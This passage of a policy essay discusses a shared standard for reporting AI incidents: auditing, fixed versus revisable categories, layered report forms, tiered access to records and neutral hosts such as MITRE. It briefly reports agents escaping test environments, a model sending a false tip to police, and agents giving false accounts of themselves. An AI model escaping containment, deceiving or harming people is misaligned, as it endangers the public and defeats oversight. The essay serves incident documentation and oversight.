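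Auditors could help enforce the standard by checking whether a developer had reported every event that met the agreed definition. The companies in the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*. However, if each company's auditor decided separately what makes an action "significant", the companies' counts would still differ. The auditors could avoid this by judging the same sample cases each year and comparing their answers.

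### Would an early standard fix the wrong categories?

One objection is that it is too soon to set a shared standard. Nobody knows how AI agents will fail in two years, and a list of categories written now would reflect the break-outs of 2026. NIST's terms have already shifted. Someone who uses a chatbot to write fake invoices would fall under misuse in the May proposal, but not under the October definition of a control incident, because the chatbot followed its user's instructions. Once companies have built software around a set of categories, they will resist changing those categories.

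PHUSE says a first version will be incomplete and that getting 80% of the way is better than staying at the start. This is sensible advice for a company learning to use a standard, but a regulator also has to consider how much it will cost everyone to revise the standard later.

SEND's team could rework the format between 2007 and 2009 because few companies were using it. The FDA made it compulsory only after a trial, a published version and two years' notice. AI developers could begin in the same way, by exchanging a few dozen old incidents in a draft format and seeing which questions they couldn't answer. They wouldn't need 14 years, since all the evidence is already electronic.

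The objection is much stronger against fixed categories than against fixed factual fields. A developer that records the facts of an incident now can recategorize it later, while one that waits for the right categories may lose those facts. So a standard could require a few factual fields now and leave the categories open to yearly revision, with a version number in every record.

The factual fields also need some flexibility, because agents will gain tools that today's lists don't mention. But PHUSE warns that a standard stops being one if it becomes too flexible. Companies often have their own "flavours" of SEND. For instance, a company may make an optional field compulsory in its own data, which doesn't harm a pool. But it does harm a pool when each company leaves out different optional fields.

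### Keeping the form short

Developers dealing with an AI incident are likely to be too rushed to fill in a long form. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework Global Edition* (2023) proposes a way round this problem in cybersecurity by dividing a report into three layers: general questions for every incident, questions that depend on the type of incident, and further technical details. Authorities can make the last layer optional or say which organisations must complete it.

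A form for AI incidents could use the same layers:

| Layer | An agent leaves its test environment | A chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Every incident | Model and build, dates, how the developer found out | The same |
| This type of incident | Permissions, systems reached, state of the network block | Harm to the user, state of the content filter, whether the user was a child |
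| Technical details | Full record of tool calls, flaw that the agent used | Relevant messages, filter scores |

Neither developer has to answer questions meant for the other's incident. But safeguards and permissions belong in the second layer, because many developers would probably leave them blank if they were in an optional third layer.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024), a version of the proposal written for CISA, also recommends that the government process reports automatically and use existing industry formats. Developers could automate their side of the reporting too. According to PHUSE, a laboratory can make its instruments and databases produce standard data from the start, or convert everything at the end, which would probably require manual work by specialists.

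AI developers should find it fairly easy to produce standard data from the start. The software that launches an agent already has the build number, the start time and the list of permissions, and could copy them into the record. Staff would then have to write only the parts that need judgement. The software should take these values from the developer's settings, not from the agent's account of itself, which could be false.

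### Who gets to see which fields

Good records contain things that companies would rather keep private. A description of how an agent escaped may help another developer's agent escape, and an internal build number can reveal that a developer has an unreleased model. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's workshop also worried about private information in prompts and outputs.

The legal risk is probably a bigger deterrent. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police, who heard about it in early October, complained about the delay. An analyst needs those dates to judge how well Anthropic's monitoring works, and a lawyer suing the company would want them for the same reason. Hoefer notes that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to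 someone trying to prevent the next incident.

The October practices do little to reduce this fear. National Law Review notes that they do not address legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. It advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Companies that follow this advice may share less of their analysis. National Law Review also expects the voluntary practices to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, so a developer that reports a lapse may supply evidence that it fell short.

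The task force's structure may add to the worry. One committee handles reporting, and another, led by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, handles law enforcement. The Justice Department has set up its own group to coordinate civil and criminal cases and serve as its main contact with the task force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors may have little interest in a developer that reports an accident, since the memorandum that created the group is mainly about foreign states, criminals and fraud, but developers can't be sure of that.

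In aviation, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while the FAA enforces the rules. AI developers could similarly send their safety data to a neutral host with no enforcement role.

MITRE, the non-profit that holds the airlines' pooled data, launched an exchange for AI incidents in October 2024. Anyone could report an incident, and a group of trusted contributors would receive the anonymised data. The 16 named collaborators on the wider project included Microsoft, Intel and several banks, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

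A host could give different people access to different parts of a record:

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including raw prompts and logs |
| The host's analysts | The coded record, with the developer's name and the build number |
| Rival developers | The coded record without the name, and details of the escape once affected companies have fixed the flaw |
| The public | Combined rates and general lessons |

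Removing names works less well for AI developers than for airlines. An airline's report could have come from any of more than 220 operators in the American programme. If the six companies in the White House accord formed a pool, each would recognise its own incidents and know that any other came from one of five rivals. A record that mentioned a web-browsing agent and a particular week might narrow that to one. The host could make the date and product type less specific, but analysts need those details to compare similar incidents. It would be better for the host to keep the full records private, run the comparisons itself and share only the results.

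Employees who want to report a problem their company has kept quiet need a different kind of protection. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides from the NIST workshop, suggests a de-identified channel for engineers and whistleblowers. It also suggests a compulsory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could validate and investigate. These two ideas conflict, because an investigator can't easily ask an anonymous engineer for more details, or tell whether the engineer and the company have reported the same event.

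A neutral host doesn't remove the legal risk entirely, since a court might order it to hand over the names. It could delete them after checking each record, but then it couldn't link a follow-up report to the first or calculate a rate for each developer. To keep the names safely, it would need legislators to protect the records from use in court while still letting regulators and victims get the same facts from the developer.
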